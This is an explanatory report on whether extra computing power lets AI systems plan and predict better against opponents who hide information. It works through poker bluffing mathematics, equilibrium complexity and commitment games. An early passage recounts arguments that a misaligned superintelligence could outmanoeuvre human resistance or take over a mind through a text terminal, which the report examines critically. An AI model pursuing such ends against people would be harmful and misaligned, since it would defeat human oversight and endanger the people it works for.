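# Does Greater Computing Power Improve Prediction and Planning When Opponents Hide Information?

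## The question and the concepts it needs

In poker, Stratego and many other games, each player knows something the others don't, and much of the skill lies in hiding what you know, guessing what others know and misleading them. For decades people played these games better than computers did, but that has changed. Libratus, a program that Tuomas Sandholm and Noam Brown built at Carnegie Mellon University, beat four leading professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em in January 2017. Their next program, Pluribus, beat professionals at six-player tables in 2019. By August 2025 the program Ataraxos had beaten the most decorated player in the history of Stratego, a board game in which each side arranges its pieces in secret.

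Computers overtook people at chess, where both players see the whole board, twenty years before they did so at poker, where players hide their cards and can bluff. Bluffing looks like a more social skill, closer to what people do when they bargain, campaign or fight. The poker results therefore suggest an argument: computers mastered bluffing by calculating, and calculation gets cheaper every year, so faster computers and better algorithms should in time bring mastery of negotiation, markets, politics and war. This report asks whether that argument holds, and how far.

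### Who draws the inference, and why it matters

The builders of the poker programs say their methods could be used outside poker. Sandholm told Eadicicco (2017), in *This Researcher Programmed the Perfect Poker-Playing Computer*, that the best AI's strategic reasoning with hidden cards had "surpassed that of the best humans", and that companies therefore had a strong reason to start using such software in their dealings. He named business negotiation, military planning, cybersecurity, finance and some kinds of medical treatment. *Super-Human AI for Strategic Reasoning*, a 2017 conference paper on Libratus, adds political campaigns. Brown told Kahn (2019), in *A New A.I. Is Running the Table Against Poker Pros*, that Pluribus could serve in "countless scenarios". According to Mönch's *Poker Robot Implementing Defense Innovation Unit Programme*, the US Department of Defense gave Sandholm's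 company Strategy Robot a $10 million contract to investigate how his algorithms might apply to military simulations.

Sandholm limited his claim for his algorithms to "any situation that can be modeled theoretically as a game", so its reach depends on how many situations can be modeled that way.

The inference matters most to people who forecast what advanced AI could do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom listed "strategizing", making long-term plans toward distant goals, among the superpowers that an AI might acquire. Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, dispute that item in particular, mainly because they think the world is too chaotic for elaborate plans to be worth making. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract the arguments about AI risk from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast. A leading argument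 among the pessimists, which twelve speakers made, is that a misaligned superintelligence, one with the wrong goals, would pursue ends that have no place for humans. That argument is strongest if the machine could also outwit people who resist it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) collects claims that it could. One is that a machine that thinks faster and better than a human could probably take over a human mind through a text-only terminal.

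*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes solving technical problems from acting where other agents respond. Anyone who describes an AI outmanoeuvring human resistance therefore has to explain where that ability would come from. The poker results look like an explanation, or at least the start of one.

Whether greater computing power improves planning depends on what people lack when they plan badly. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) attributes bad planning to limits on attention, memory and computation, all of which a machine might relax. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) takes the opposite view, that extra compute helps greatly with well-structured problems such as chess or theorem proving but has diminishing returns in open-ended ones. Both could be right about different cases. A computer can help a negotiator who loses because she could not think through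 forty possible counter-offers. If she loses because she did not know that the seller had a second buyer, more calculation can at best give her the odds that one exists, and only if she has some evidence to calculate from.

### Four things that "computing power" can mean

Compute is the amount of calculation a system does. People use "more computing power" for four different quantities, which affect compute in different ways.

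Hardware speed is the rate at which a machine calculates. Faster hardware alone gives the same answer sooner, which helps a player who is short of time or has more to calculate. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) put the long-run growth in compute per dollar at a factor of about 1.5 per year over six decades.

Training compute is the calculation done before the first real move. Libratus used it to play simulated hands against itself (self-play), which produced a blueprint strategy, a coarse plan for the whole game.

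Test-time search is extra calculation on the current decision during play. Two-player no-limit hold'em has about 10<sup>161</sup> decision points, far too many to prepare for in advance. Libratus therefore recomputed its strategy for the rest of the hand as play progressed, a technique called subgame solving.

Algorithmic efficiency is how much performance a method gets from a given amount of compute. Genewein and colleagues instead measure the compute needed to reach a set level of performance, and estimate that it falls about threefold a year. For example, Brown and Sandholm report in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* that skipping unpromising actions during self-play made Libratus's training algorithm three times as fast on the same machines.

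Genewein and colleagues multiply yearly growth factors of 1.5 for hardware, 2.5 for investment and 3 for algorithms to get 11.25, which they round down to a tenfold yearly growth in "effective compute". This is a reasonable way to track the industry, but the efficiency estimates come largely from image recognition and language tasks, and the same rate may not hold for games with hidden information. The combined figure also doesn't show how much each factor contributed to a given result. In Stratego, an earlier industrial project spent millions of dollars on computation and fell short of the best humans, while Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, trained Ataraxos for a few thousand. A forecast based on hardware trends alone could have correctly predicted that AI would master Stratego, but it would have been wrong about why.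 Genewein and colleagues themselves warn that brute-force search with more compute fails in virtually every domain beyond toy problems, including chess, and that the breakthroughs came from searching more cleverly.

### The vocabulary of games

Matching pennies, a children's game, illustrates most of the terms. Ann and Bob each put down a coin, heads or tails, without seeing the other's choice. Ann wins a penny from Bob if the coins match and loses one to him if they differ.

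Hidden information is anything relevant that one party knows and another does not. Its two kinds call for different remedies. A player has imperfect information when they cannot see everything that has happened in the game. For example, in matching pennies, Bob does not know which side Ann's coin shows. A player has incomplete information when they do not know the other players' payoffs, options or type. If a friend has secretly promised Bob ten pence every time he shows tails, Ann still knows the rules of matching pennies, but she no longer knows Bob's payoffs.

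Writers often confuse incomplete information with imperfect information. Mönch describes poker as a game of "incomplete information", although only the cards are hidden and everyone knows the other players want chips. Theorists can turn incomplete information into imperfect information by treating the other player's type as a card dealt at the start, but they need the odds of each type. They can calculate the odds for cards from the makeup of the deck, but they have no similar basis for calculating the odds for Bob's friend.

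An information set is the set of all situations that a player cannot tell apart, given what she has seen. For Bob, "Ann chose heads" and "Ann chose tails" are in the same information set, so he has to use one plan for both. In Texas hold'em, when a player has seen only her own two cards, her information set includes all 1,225 hands her opponent could have.

A mixed strategy is a plan that chooses among actions at random with set probabilities, such as tossing the coin instead of placing it. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) explains that a player may need to randomize to stop an opponent from learning too much. Randomizing does not have this benefit in chess, because chess has no hidden information to protect.

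In a zero-sum game one side's gain is the other's loss, as with the pennies. In a general-sum game both can gain or both can lose. If a seller would accept £4,000 for a used car and a buyer would pay up to £5,000, any price in between leaves both better off than no sale, though the seller wants a higher price and the buyer a lower one. *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning in games, describes games that are not zero-sum as close to everyday life.

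The remaining terms need a little arithmetic. Let Ann show heads with probability *p* and Bob with probability *q*. The coins match with probability *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), and Ann's average winnings per round come to

(2*p* − 1)(2*q* − 1) pence.

If Ann sets *p* to one half, the first bracket is zero and she breaks even on average whatever Bob does. The same goes for Bob. When both toss fair coins, neither can gain by changing only their own strategy. A set of strategies with that property is called a Nash equilibrium. The game value is the average result that each side of a two-player zero-sum game can guarantee itself by playing its best strategy. Here it is zero for both.

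A strategy's exploitability is how much more than the game value a perfect opponent could win against it. If Ann shows heads 60% of the time, Bob's best reply is to show tails every time. He then wins 60 rounds in a hundred and loses 40, so he gains an average of 0.2 pence per round, which is Ann's exploitability. If she shows heads with probability *p*, her exploitability is |2*p* − 1| pence. Brown and Sandholm define exploitability in the same way for poker, as how much more a strategy would lose to a worst-case opponent than an exact solution of the game would.

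Ann's guarantee does not require her to predict Bob. If she chooses by tossing a coin, she wins nothing from him on average, even if he always shows heads. To profit, she would have to notice his habit and show heads every time, but if Bob was only pretending, he could then switch to tails and take a penny from her every round. Brown and Sandholm write that, to a first approximation, Libratus did not try to exploit its opponents' mistakes. It still won money because poker, unlike matching pennies, gives people many ways to make losing mistakes against a sound strategy. Its victory is therefore evidence about planning under hidden information far more than about predicting what particular people will do, but the popular version of the inference treats the two as the same.

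### Three things that "improves" can mean

A claim that compute "improves" play is ambiguous without a stated comparison.

An agent can be compared with the same agent given less compute. Brown and Sandholm did this by playing Libratus against an older poker program, once with only Libratus's blueprint strategy and once with subgame solving as well. This is the cleanest test of the effect of extra calculation because little else changes.

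Relative skill decides matches and wars, and it can stay the same while both sides improve. If two rival trading firms double their computing budgets, each may forecast more accurately than before without earning more from the other. The choice of opponent also matters. Barak and Edelman argue that a future AI with long-term plans would face people with AI tools of their own, so the famous matches against unaided humans may measure the wrong gap.

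The last comparison is with the best possible result. In a two-player zero-sum game, exploitability can in principle measure the distance from that result exactly. In practice, Brown and Sandholm calculated it on scaled-down versions of poker with two or three rounds of betting. Beating professionals at the full game does not show how far the winner was from perfect play. Outside games, even the best possible result may be poor. Genewein and colleagues count incomplete knowledge and the finite precision of measurement among the limits that would apply even to a superintelligence. Someone predicting the toss of a fair coin, for example, will be right half the time however much computing power they have.

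The three can lead to different conclusions about the same case. When Ann switches from a 60–40 habit to a fair coin, she improves on her former self and reaches the best guarantee the game allows. But if Bob was tossing a fair coin all along, her average winnings against him do not change.

### Six features that the poker programs rely on

Poker hides cards, but in most other respects it is an unusually obliging subject for calculation. Its programs depend on six of its features.

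1. Known rules. The rule book fixes who acts when, who sees what and which hand wins. The Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center quotes Sandholm on how Libratus prepared: "We didn't actually look at any data, just the rules of the game".

2. Known payoffs. Chips measure success, everyone counts them alike, and a program can score any finished hand without asking anybody's opinion.

3. A fast exact simulator. Because the rules are complete, a computer can deal and play out imaginary hands in enormous numbers, and each one is a true specimen of poker. Sokota and colleagues, whose Stratego program has the same need, limit their own claim about practical uses to problems for which people can build "fast, accurate simulators".

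4. Opposed interests. In the two-player game whatever one side wins the other loses, and the guarantee that Ann enjoys in matching pennies rests on this. With three or more players it lapses, since two of them can hurt the third, on purpose or by accident. Pluribus won at six-player tables without it.

5. A closed list of actions. A player may fold, call or raise, and although there are thousands of possible raises, they differ only in size. Libratus could treat a bet of $101 much like a bet of $100. No player can offer the opponent a share of next week's winnings or propose a different game.

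6. Endless repetition. The match against Libratus ran to 120,000 hands, enough for luck to average out and for a small edge to show. Self-play repeats the game many more times than that before the match begins.

Sandholm's condition that a situation "can be modeled theoretically as a game" involves several of these at once. Someone has to write the model, and for poker the rules already supplied it. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) suggests that intelligence may lie largely in specifying a realistic set of possibilities, and that a machine is no more intelligent than a person merely because it computes faster, just as an abacus is not. That may be too strict a definition of intelligence, but Libratus never had to specify the possibilities itself.

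A situation can have some of these features without the others, so the contribution of each can be studied separately. A sealed-bid auction has fixed rules and a closed list of actions, but no bidder knows what the lot is worth to the others. In a pay dispute, both sides want the firm to survive, and either can raise a new issue at any time. A war has no fixed rules or exact simulator, and the same war never happens twice. Only the opposed interests remain, and only in part, since both governments may prefer a truce to ruin.

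## How bluffing is calculated

A bluff is a bet on a hand that would lose if the opponent called. The mathematician Harold Kuhn completely solved a small version of poker in his 1950 paper *A Simplified Two-Person Poker*, where he noted the common belief that the game's psychological side put it beyond mathematics. Tuomas Sandholm, speaking of programs such as his own Libratus, told Communications of the ACM that bluffing is "a mathematical phenomenon", not a psychological one.

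When two players have directly opposed interests, either can work out how often to bluff from the size of the pot, the size of the bet and the odds of holding a strong hand, without needing to know what the other is thinking.

### One hand worked through

The simplest example is a last round of betting that Ferguson and Ferguson call Basic Endgame in *The Endgame in Poker*. Suppose the pot holds £1, and Ann is equally likely to have an unbeatable hand or a worthless one. She knows which, but Bob knows only the odds. Ann can check or bet £1. If she checks, the better hand wins the pot. If she bets, Bob can fold and give her the pot, or call by adding £1 of his own. If he calls, the better hand wins all £3.

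If we count the pot as belonging to neither player yet, Ann gains £1 when she bets and Bob folds. When he calls, she gains £2 with the unbeatable hand (the pot and his £1) and loses £1 with the worthless one. She should always bet her unbeatable hands, because betting gets her at least the £1 she would get by checking. We still have to work out how often Ann should bet a worthless hand and how often Bob should call.

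When Ann bets, Bob has to risk £1 to win £2. If a share *s* of her bets are bluffs, calling gains him on average

2*s* − (1 − *s*) = 3*s* − 1 pounds.

If more than a third of Ann's bets are bluffs, her opponent profits by calling every time. If fewer than a third are, he should fold every time. At exactly a third, calling and folding are equally good, and he can't take advantage of her. In a hundred hands, Ann has about fifty unbeatable ones and bets them all, so she needs twenty-five bluffs. She should therefore bluff with half of her worthless hands.

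The same reasoning, applied to Ann, determines how often Bob should call. Ann gets nothing by checking a worthless hand. If she bets, she gains £1 when he folds and loses £1 when he calls. If he calls less than half the time, she should bluff with every worthless hand, and if he calls more than half the time, she should never bluff. He therefore calls exactly half the time. Ferguson and Ferguson call this method the indifference principle, because each player chooses frequencies that make the other's options equally good.

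Ann's unbeatable hands earn £2 half the time and £1 the other half, or £1.50 on average. Her worthless hands earn nothing on average, whether she bets them or not. The two kinds are equally likely, so she averages 75p a hand, or 0.75 of the pot.

More generally, if Ann bluffs with a share *x* of her worthless hands and Bob calls a share *y* of her bets, her average in pounds is

½(1 + *y*) + ½*x*(1 − 2*y*) = 0.75 − (*x* − ½)(*y* − ½).

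The right-hand side is matching pennies again, played for a quarter of the stake, plus 75p for Ann. As before, either player can make the product zero by choosing one half. The table shows Ann's average for nine combinations.

| | Bob always folds | Bob calls half the time | Bob always calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann never bluffs | 50p | 75p | £1 |
| Ann bluffs with half her worthless hands | 75p | 75p | 75p |
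| Ann bluffs with all her worthless hands | £1 | 75p | 50p |

If Ann never bluffs, Bob's best reply is to fold to every bet, so she wins the pot only when she has the unbeatable hand and averages 50p. If she always bluffs, his best reply is to call every time, and her losses on bluffs bring her average down to 50p again. Bob's simple strategies cost him just as much. If he always calls, Ann can stop bluffing and average £1, and if he always folds, she can average £1 by betting every hand.

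### What calculation can add, and what it can't

Calculation is worth 25p a hand to each of them in this game. It raises Ann's winnings from 50p to 75p if she used to bluff every time or never, and it reduces what Bob concedes from £1 to 75p. Further calculation gains them nothing. While Ann plays her half-and-half strategy, Bob concedes 75p on average even if he has the fastest computer in the world.

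If Bob can see Ann's cards and she knows it, he folds whenever she has the unbeatable hand and calls whenever she bluffs. She therefore stops bluffing, and her winnings average 50p a hand. Seeing her cards helps Bob as much as calculation did, and it requires no arithmetic. If he sees them in secret and she keeps bluffing as before, she wins the £1 pot on half of the hands and loses £1 on a quarter of them, so her average falls to 25p.

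The rules of the game also affect the result. Ferguson and Ferguson show that Ann should always bet the maximum the rules allow. If she could bet £9 into the £1 pot, she would bluff with 90% of her worthless hands, Bob would call one bet in ten, and she would average 95p. A second round of betting helps her even more. If she can bet the size of the pot and then, after a call, bet the size of the new pot, Bob's best reply is to fold to the first bet, and she averages the full £1. Bob plays as well as before in these versions, but the rules put him in a worse position, which he cannot escape by calculating.

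The calculation also requires Ann and Bob to agree on the chance that she has the winning hand. The example assumes it is one half. In a real game it depends on the cards showing and on everything both players did earlier in the hand, and Ferguson and Ferguson write that it would be "truly remarkable" if both arrived at the same estimate. This affects Bob less than Ann, whose bluffing frequency depends on that chance. Bob's calling frequency is the pot divided by the sum of the pot and the bet, as long as the chance that Ann has the winning hand is below a limit, which is two-thirds for a bet the size of the pot.

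### Von Neumann's and Kuhn's poker

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern devoted a section of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), the book that founded game theory, to poker. *On the Borel and von Neumann Poker Models*, by Ferguson and Ferguson, restates and solves a version of their game. Each player puts one unit into the pot and receives a random number between 0 and 1 as a hand, and the higher number wins. The first player may check or bet. If the first player bets, the second may call or fold but cannot raise.

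When the bet is two units, the same size as the pot, the first player should bet with every hand above 7/9 or below 1/9 and check with the rest. The second player should call with every hand above 5/9. The first player therefore bets with strong hands two-ninths of the time and bluffs one-ninth of the time, so one bet in three is a bluff, as in Ann's case. On average, the first player gains one-ninth of a unit per hand.

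It is better to bluff with the worst hands than with middling ones. Ferguson and Ferguson explain that a bluffer expects to lose if called, so the quality of the hand hardly matters in a bluff, whereas a player who checks with a middling hand will sometimes win the pot.

In this solution, the first player decides whether to bluff based on their own hand, without randomizing. The second player cannot see that hand, so the bluffs are as hard to predict as random ones. Norman shows in *Bluffing as a mixed strategy* that this solution depends on having a single bet size. If the first player can choose among many sizes, von Neumann and Morgenstern's equilibrium no longer exists, and in Norman's solution players with low hands have to randomize.

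Kuhn's game has only three cards, numbered 1 to 3. Each player puts in one unit and draws a card, and the only bet allowed is one more unit. The first player can bet or pass. After a pass, the second player can bet, and the first can then call or give up. Even so, the first player has 27 complete plans for the game and the second has 64. Kuhn cut these to eight and four by removing plans that could not help, such as calling a bet with the 1, and solved the remaining game by hand.

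After a pass, the second player should always bet with the 3 and should bluff with the 1 a third of the time. An opponent who holds the 2 considers these cards equally likely, so one bet in four is a bluff. The share is lower than Ann's because the bet is only half the pot. The opponent risks one unit to win three, and these better odds for calling mean the second player has to bluff less. When facing a bet, the second player should call with the 2 a third of the time.

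The first player has more freedom and can bet the 3 at any frequency, as long as they bet the 1 a third as often. With best play on both sides, the first player loses an eighteenth of a unit per hand, which Kuhn attributed to having to act first. He also found that small changes in the stakes alter the right amount of bluffing. If the bet is twice the ante, for example, neither player should bluff and the game is even.

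Kuhn thought the obstacles to analysing full-size poker were "computational", except for the restriction to two players. Adding players can raise a different problem, since the three-player game in Nash and Shapley's *A Simple Three-Person Poker Game* has no well-defined value at some ratios of ante to bet. For two players the difficulty was one of size, and programs now approximate the solution of much larger games by regret minimisation, in which a program plays against itself and gradually shifts toward the actions that would have done better.

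### The price of playing safe

Ann's half-and-half strategy, like the fair coin in matching pennies, protects her from a clever opponent but makes nothing extra from a foolish one. If Bob called 80% of the time, Ann could stop bluffing and earn an average of £1.80 from each unbeatable hand, or 90p a hand overall. That is 15p a hand more than her equilibrium strategy earns.

To collect that 15p, she has to play in a way that Bob can exploit. If she never bluffs and Bob notices, he can fold to every bet and limit her to 50p, 25p less than she could have guaranteed herself.

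Equilibrium play profits from some mistakes without any change of strategy. If Ann checked an unbeatable hand, she would get £1 instead of the £1.50 she would average by betting, since Bob calls half the time. Bob would gain 50p on average without noticing anything about her play. Libratus won its match through mistakes of this kind. Michael Bowling, a poker researcher at the University of Alberta, told Communications of the ACM that in the two-player game he had no reason to care about an opponent's mistakes. Sandholm conceded in the same article that programs like his may not take the most money from an opponent, "especially from a weak opponent".

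Winning more requires opponent modelling, which means estimating how a particular opponent plays and adjusting to profit from it. Large habits show up fairly soon. If Bob calls sixteen bets out of twenty, Ann can be fairly confident that he calls too often, since a player who decided by tossing a fair coin would make at least that many calls about six times in a thousand. If he calls 55% of the time, the habit is much harder to detect. Ann would have to see about 400 of his replies before the difference from 50% reached two standard errors, and exploiting it would earn her 2.5p a hand.

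Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, define safe exploitation as taking advantage of an opponent while guaranteeing at least the game value on average. They note that the methods had worked in small games, where researchers usually know the equilibrium in advance. In no-limit Texas hold'em, programs have only an approximate equilibrium, which a perfect opponent could beat. Jeary and Turrini therefore suggest guaranteeing only that the program will do no worse than the worst result its approximate strategy allows.

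The program in Li and Huang's *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) lets the user limit how much it risks losing. It counts how often the opponent takes each action in a dozen broad types of situation. It acts on a frequency only when the data show that it differs from equilibrium by more than ten percentage points, and then it assumes the smallest deviation consistent with the data. Next it computes a reply to an opponent who has the suspected habit with a set probability and otherwise plays freely. Finally, it calculates how much a perfect opponent could win against that reply, and uses the reply only if that amount is within the limit. If the program has misjudged its opponent, it may miss a profit, but its expected loss stays within the limit.

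If Ann bluffs with a quarter of her worthless hands instead of half, she gets half of the extra profit and takes half of the risk. A larger game can offer a much better compromise because it has many places where the program can adjust its play, and the program can favour adjustments that an opponent would find hard to punish. In Leduc hold'em, a miniature poker game that researchers use for testing, Li and Huang found a reply to one opponent that captured 46% of the available gain with only 6% of the exploitability of the most profitable reply. The trade-off varied a lot between opponents, so these figures should not be taken as a general rate.

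Li and Huang also tested cruder programs. One that waited for strong evidence before acting did not act against any of twelve opponents whose errors were small and scattered. Another that immediately made the most profitable reply to any weaknesses it detected lost 0.66 chips a hand against one of these opponents. Across 24 scripted opponents, Li and Huang's method gained 6.2 times as much as the cautious program once play had stabilized.

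These results come from a preprint, and from games small enough for a computer to calculate exactly what a perfect opponent would win. In a somewhat larger version of Leduc, the method also had too little evidence, because short matches often ended before the program could confirm a weakness. It confirmed more weaknesses in longer matches. A faster computer would not have helped, because the program needed more hands against that opponent. Modelling an opponent, like playing without seeing the cards, is therefore limited by missing information, which the program gains from each decision the opponent makes.

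### Reading players' bodies

Players at a real table also give away information through hesitation, nervousness and mannerisms, which poker players call tells. Ferguson and Ferguson, in *The Endgame in Poker*, distinguish tells from hidden cards because a player does not know about their own tell and so cannot allow for it. Bob's secret look at Ann's cards was an extreme case of this. Even an unreliable tell helps the opponent. Suppose Bob can read Ann correctly 60% of the time, both when she is strong and when she is bluffing, and calls only when he reads a bluff. If she keeps to her equilibrium strategy, her average falls from 75p to 65p.

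ESPN showed an AI tool for reading tells during the 2026 World Series of Poker, built by Luke Geel, an AI engineer who works for the US Air Force. According to Dagens PS's *Ny AI avslöjar om du bluffar*, a Swedish article relaying Wired's reporting, the tool measured players' blinking, eye movements, posture and chip handling to estimate whether a player had a strong hand, was waiting for a card or was bluffing. Pereira (2026) describes in *AI vs Your Poker Face* how it built a database of each player's behaviour by comparing the player's movements with how the hands turned out.

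The tool analysed camera footage for viewers and did not help anyone play. Pokerati's *More Eyes on the WSOP* (2026) reported that the producers planned to analyse players only after their elimination, to keep the readings from anyone still at the table. Its use on television therefore could not show whether a player with such readings would win more. Dagens PS also does not report how often the tool was right, so its accuracy cannot be compared with the 60% in Bob's example.

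A modest figure seems likely. More than 9,000 people entered the tournament, but only a small fraction played at the three filmed tables, and they were on camera for a limited time. Michael Gagliano, a professional player, watched every second of the broadcasts for patterns in his opponents' behavior, but told Wired he doubted he had found much he could use. The tool had the same footage. More computing power might help it extract more from each second of video, but could not provide information about play that no one filmed.

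The professionals also object that body language is an unreliable guide to a player's cards. A player who wrongly believes his hand is strong will look confident, and a player may be nervous because the stakes are high rather than because he is bluffing. Shaun Deeb, twice the World Series of Poker's player of the year, added that cameras miss most tells, including those in the legs, breathing and pulse. Better sensors might pick up some of these. Deeb also has an obvious interest in the matter, and said he would bet on himself against the AI. ESPN dropped the tool before the final table without explanation.

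## Limits set by other players' interests and secrets

Ann's bluffing strategy earns her 75p a hand on average whatever Bob does. She can work it out alone because the game has only two players and is zero-sum, so Bob can reduce her winnings only by increasing his own. If a third player joined, or if she and Bob could both gain from a deal, she could calculate perfectly and still do badly.

### What calculation can guarantee

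In the 1990s Daphne Koller, Nimrod Megiddo and Bernhard von Stengel proved that two-player zero-sum games with hidden information can be solved in polynomial time, as long as neither player forgets what they have seen or done. This means that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the game tree, the diagram of every possible course of play. If the work grows as the cube of the tree's size, for example, doubling the size multiplies the work by eight.

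The older approach was to list every complete plan for each player and compare them all. Kuhn's three-card poker has few enough plans for that, but with thirteen cards and the same rules, the first player would have 1.6 million plans and the second 67 million. Koller, Megiddo and von Stengel described a strategy by the probability of each sequence of moves, such as "pass, then call" when holding the 2. That takes twelve numbers per player with three cards and 52 with thirteen. A computer can then find the best strategy by solving a linear program, a kind of optimization problem that computers solve routinely.

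Programs can only approximate the solution of no-limit hold'em, but that solution is a fixed target. Making a strategy less exploitable always improves the result it guarantees against all opponents.

### Finding an equilibrium when interests overlap

John Nash proved around 1950 that every finite game has at least one equilibrium, but his proof gives no fast way to find one. *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* (Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou, 2009) showed that, for games in general, finding an equilibrium is as hard as any problem in a class called PPAD.

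The standard problem in this class resembles a search through a railway network. Every line runs one way, and each station has at most one line in and one line out. You start at a station with a line out and none in, so the track must end somewhere, and you have to name a station where a track ends. The stations are numbered in binary, so each extra digit doubles the possible number of stations. With 100 digits there can be about 10<sup>30</sup>, and a computer that passed through a billion billion stations a second could take 40,000 years to reach the end. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only ten more digits in the same time. Nobody has proved that there is no shortcut, but researchers have looked for decades without finding one, and a fast general method of finding equilibria would provide it.

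The original proof needed three players. *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2007) extends the result to two, so the difficulty does not come only from the number of players. Daskalakis (2017) also lists Mehta's result that even "almost zero-sum" games are this hard. "Almost" refers to the pattern of the payoffs, not their size. If the two players' payoffs nearly cancel in every outcome, they can treat the game as zero-sum and lose little.

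Players who want exactly the same thing can face an even harder problem. In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) studied teams whose members share one goal but see different things, such as two robots that push a box together and lose time whenever they stop to communicate. If each robot receives one of two signals at every step and then chooses between two actions, a four-step plan has to cover 30 possible histories of signals. Each robot therefore has about a billion plans, and the pair has about 10<sup>18</sup> combinations. For five steps, the pair has about 10<sup>37</sup>.

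A single robot has many possible plans too, but it can keep a running estimate of the state of the world and choose its actions from that. A robot with a partner also has to allow for what the partner may have seen and would do in each case. In the proof, two agents who cannot communicate each see one square of an enormous grid and must name the tile that belongs there. Neither knows which square the other was given. To be certain that their answers never conflict, they must have agreed beforehand on a tiling for the entire grid.

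Bernstein and colleagues proved that no polynomial-time method exists for planning problems of this kind. Their result is stronger than the one for equilibria, which depends on PPAD problems having no polynomial-time method. They expect the worst cases to take doubly exponential time, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially. If the robots could freely share everything they saw, they would face the easier problem of a single planner, so a radio might help them more than a much faster processor.

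### Hard in the worst case

These worst-case theorems imply that no fast method is likely to work for every game, and that none can solve every case of the team problem, but they do not show how often hard games occur.

*Simple Search Methods For Finding A Nash Equilibrium* (Porter, Nudelman and Shoham, 2005) tested how much this matters. Its program guesses which few actions each player might use and checks whether an equilibrium exists with only those actions. It tries the smallest sets first and discards any action that another would beat in every remaining case. This takes exponential time in the worst case, but on 24 families of test games it was often faster than much more sophisticated algorithms, because many of the games have an equilibrium in which each player uses only a few actions. Later programs solved most such games with 150 actions per player in under a second, though a few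 families stayed hard for every method.

Researchers had already found the test games interesting, so these games may be easier or harder than a real negotiation. Games with random payoffs are not much of a guide either, because about 63% of large ones have an equilibrium in which nobody randomizes, and a program can find it by checking each combination of actions.

Boodaghians, Brakensiek and colleagues (2020) proved in *Smoothed Complexity of 2-player Nash Equilibria* that small random changes to the payoffs do not make general games easy to solve, again assuming that PPAD is hard. Many theorists had expected such changes to help, because they remove the bad cases of the simplex method, which can solve zero-sum games but sometimes takes exponential time. The proof takes a hard game, makes many copies of each action and adds a random zero-sum game. The zero-sum part forces both players to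 spread their choices over many actions, much as a poker player has to mix bluffs with strong bets. The random changes then average out across the copies, leaving the original hard game.

So hard games are not isolated cases, although the ones in the proof are highly artificial. A player may also accept an approximate equilibrium, in which nobody could gain more than some small fixed amount by switching strategies. For two players, known methods find one in time that grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential. Machines may still be able to plan in bargaining or politics, but given the complexity results, we cannot assume that what worked for two-player poker must work there if the computer is fast enough.

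### Which equilibrium?

If a computer does find an equilibrium in a two-player zero-sum game, it doesn't matter which one. If Ann and Bob compute different equilibria, Ann's strategy from one and Bob's strategy from the other still form an equilibrium, with the same expected payoffs. With more than two players, this is not always true, even if the game is zero-sum.

Ann, Bob and Carol play a game in which each shows a coin, and anyone whose coin differs from the other two pays each of them a penny. If all three toss their coins, they break even on average and none of them can gain by changing strategy alone, so this is an equilibrium. All three showing heads every time is also an equilibrium. If Ann has computed the first equilibrium and tosses her coin while Bob and Carol follow the second, she is the odd one out half the time and loses a penny a round on average, although all three are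 playing equilibrium strategies.

If Ann watched for a few rounds, she could switch to heads and stop losing. But Bob and Carol might have tossed coins beforehand to make a secret list of heads and tails that they both follow. Ann could then learn nothing about the next round from past ones, and she would lose a penny a round whatever she did. No amount of calculation would help her, but a copy of the list or an agreement with Carol would.

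Pluribus won at six-player poker without a guarantee against this, so its success is evidence about how professionals play and does not follow from a theorem. The problem is much more serious in Diplomacy, a board game of alliances, and designers have trained programs on records of human games to teach them what people expect.

### The cost of being a known predictor

In the game of Chicken, two drivers, Ann and Bob, speed toward each other, and each wants the other to swerve. The first number in each cell of the table is Ann's payoff and the second is Bob's.

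| | Bob swerves | Bob goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Ann swerves | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Ann goes straight | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Chicken has three equilibria: Ann goes straight and Bob swerves, Bob goes straight and Ann swerves, or each swerves with probability one half. In the third, mixed equilibrium, Ann averages 2 whether she swerves, getting 3 or 1 with equal chances, or goes straight, getting 4 or 0 with equal chances. The same is true for Bob.

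If Ann tosses a coin to decide whether to swerve or go straight, but Bob always goes straight, she averages only ½. She could have guaranteed herself 1 by always swerving, so her equilibrium strategy guarantees her less than swerving does. If each driver computes and plays the equilibrium that suits them best, both go straight and crash.

Being able to predict the other driver can leave a driver worse off. Suppose Bob can predict Ann's choice perfectly, and Ann knows it. If she decides to go straight, he will foresee it and swerve, because 1 is better than 0. So she goes straight and gets 4, and Bob gets 1, half of what he averaged in the mixed equilibrium when he could predict nothing.

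Even an imperfect forecast can have this effect. If Ann knows that Bob will act on a forecast that is right 60% of the time, she averages 2.4 by going straight and 1.8 by swerving. Any forecast better than a coin toss gives her a reason to go straight, as long as Bob acts on it.

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling explained how such weakness can be an advantage. A bargainer gains by giving up options if the other side can see that he has done so and he cannot easily reverse it. Schelling imagined a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000, though nobody else would pay more than $16,000. The buyer signs an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would cost him more than the house is worth to him, so the seller has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale. The buyer needs no special insight into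 the seller to do this, but he must commit himself before the seller does.

Bob's ability to predict Ann puts him at a disadvantage because it leaves him free to adjust to whatever she does. He could remove that disadvantage by locking his steering wheel in place where Ann could see it, before she chose. He would then benefit from moving first, and the quality of his predictions would no longer matter.

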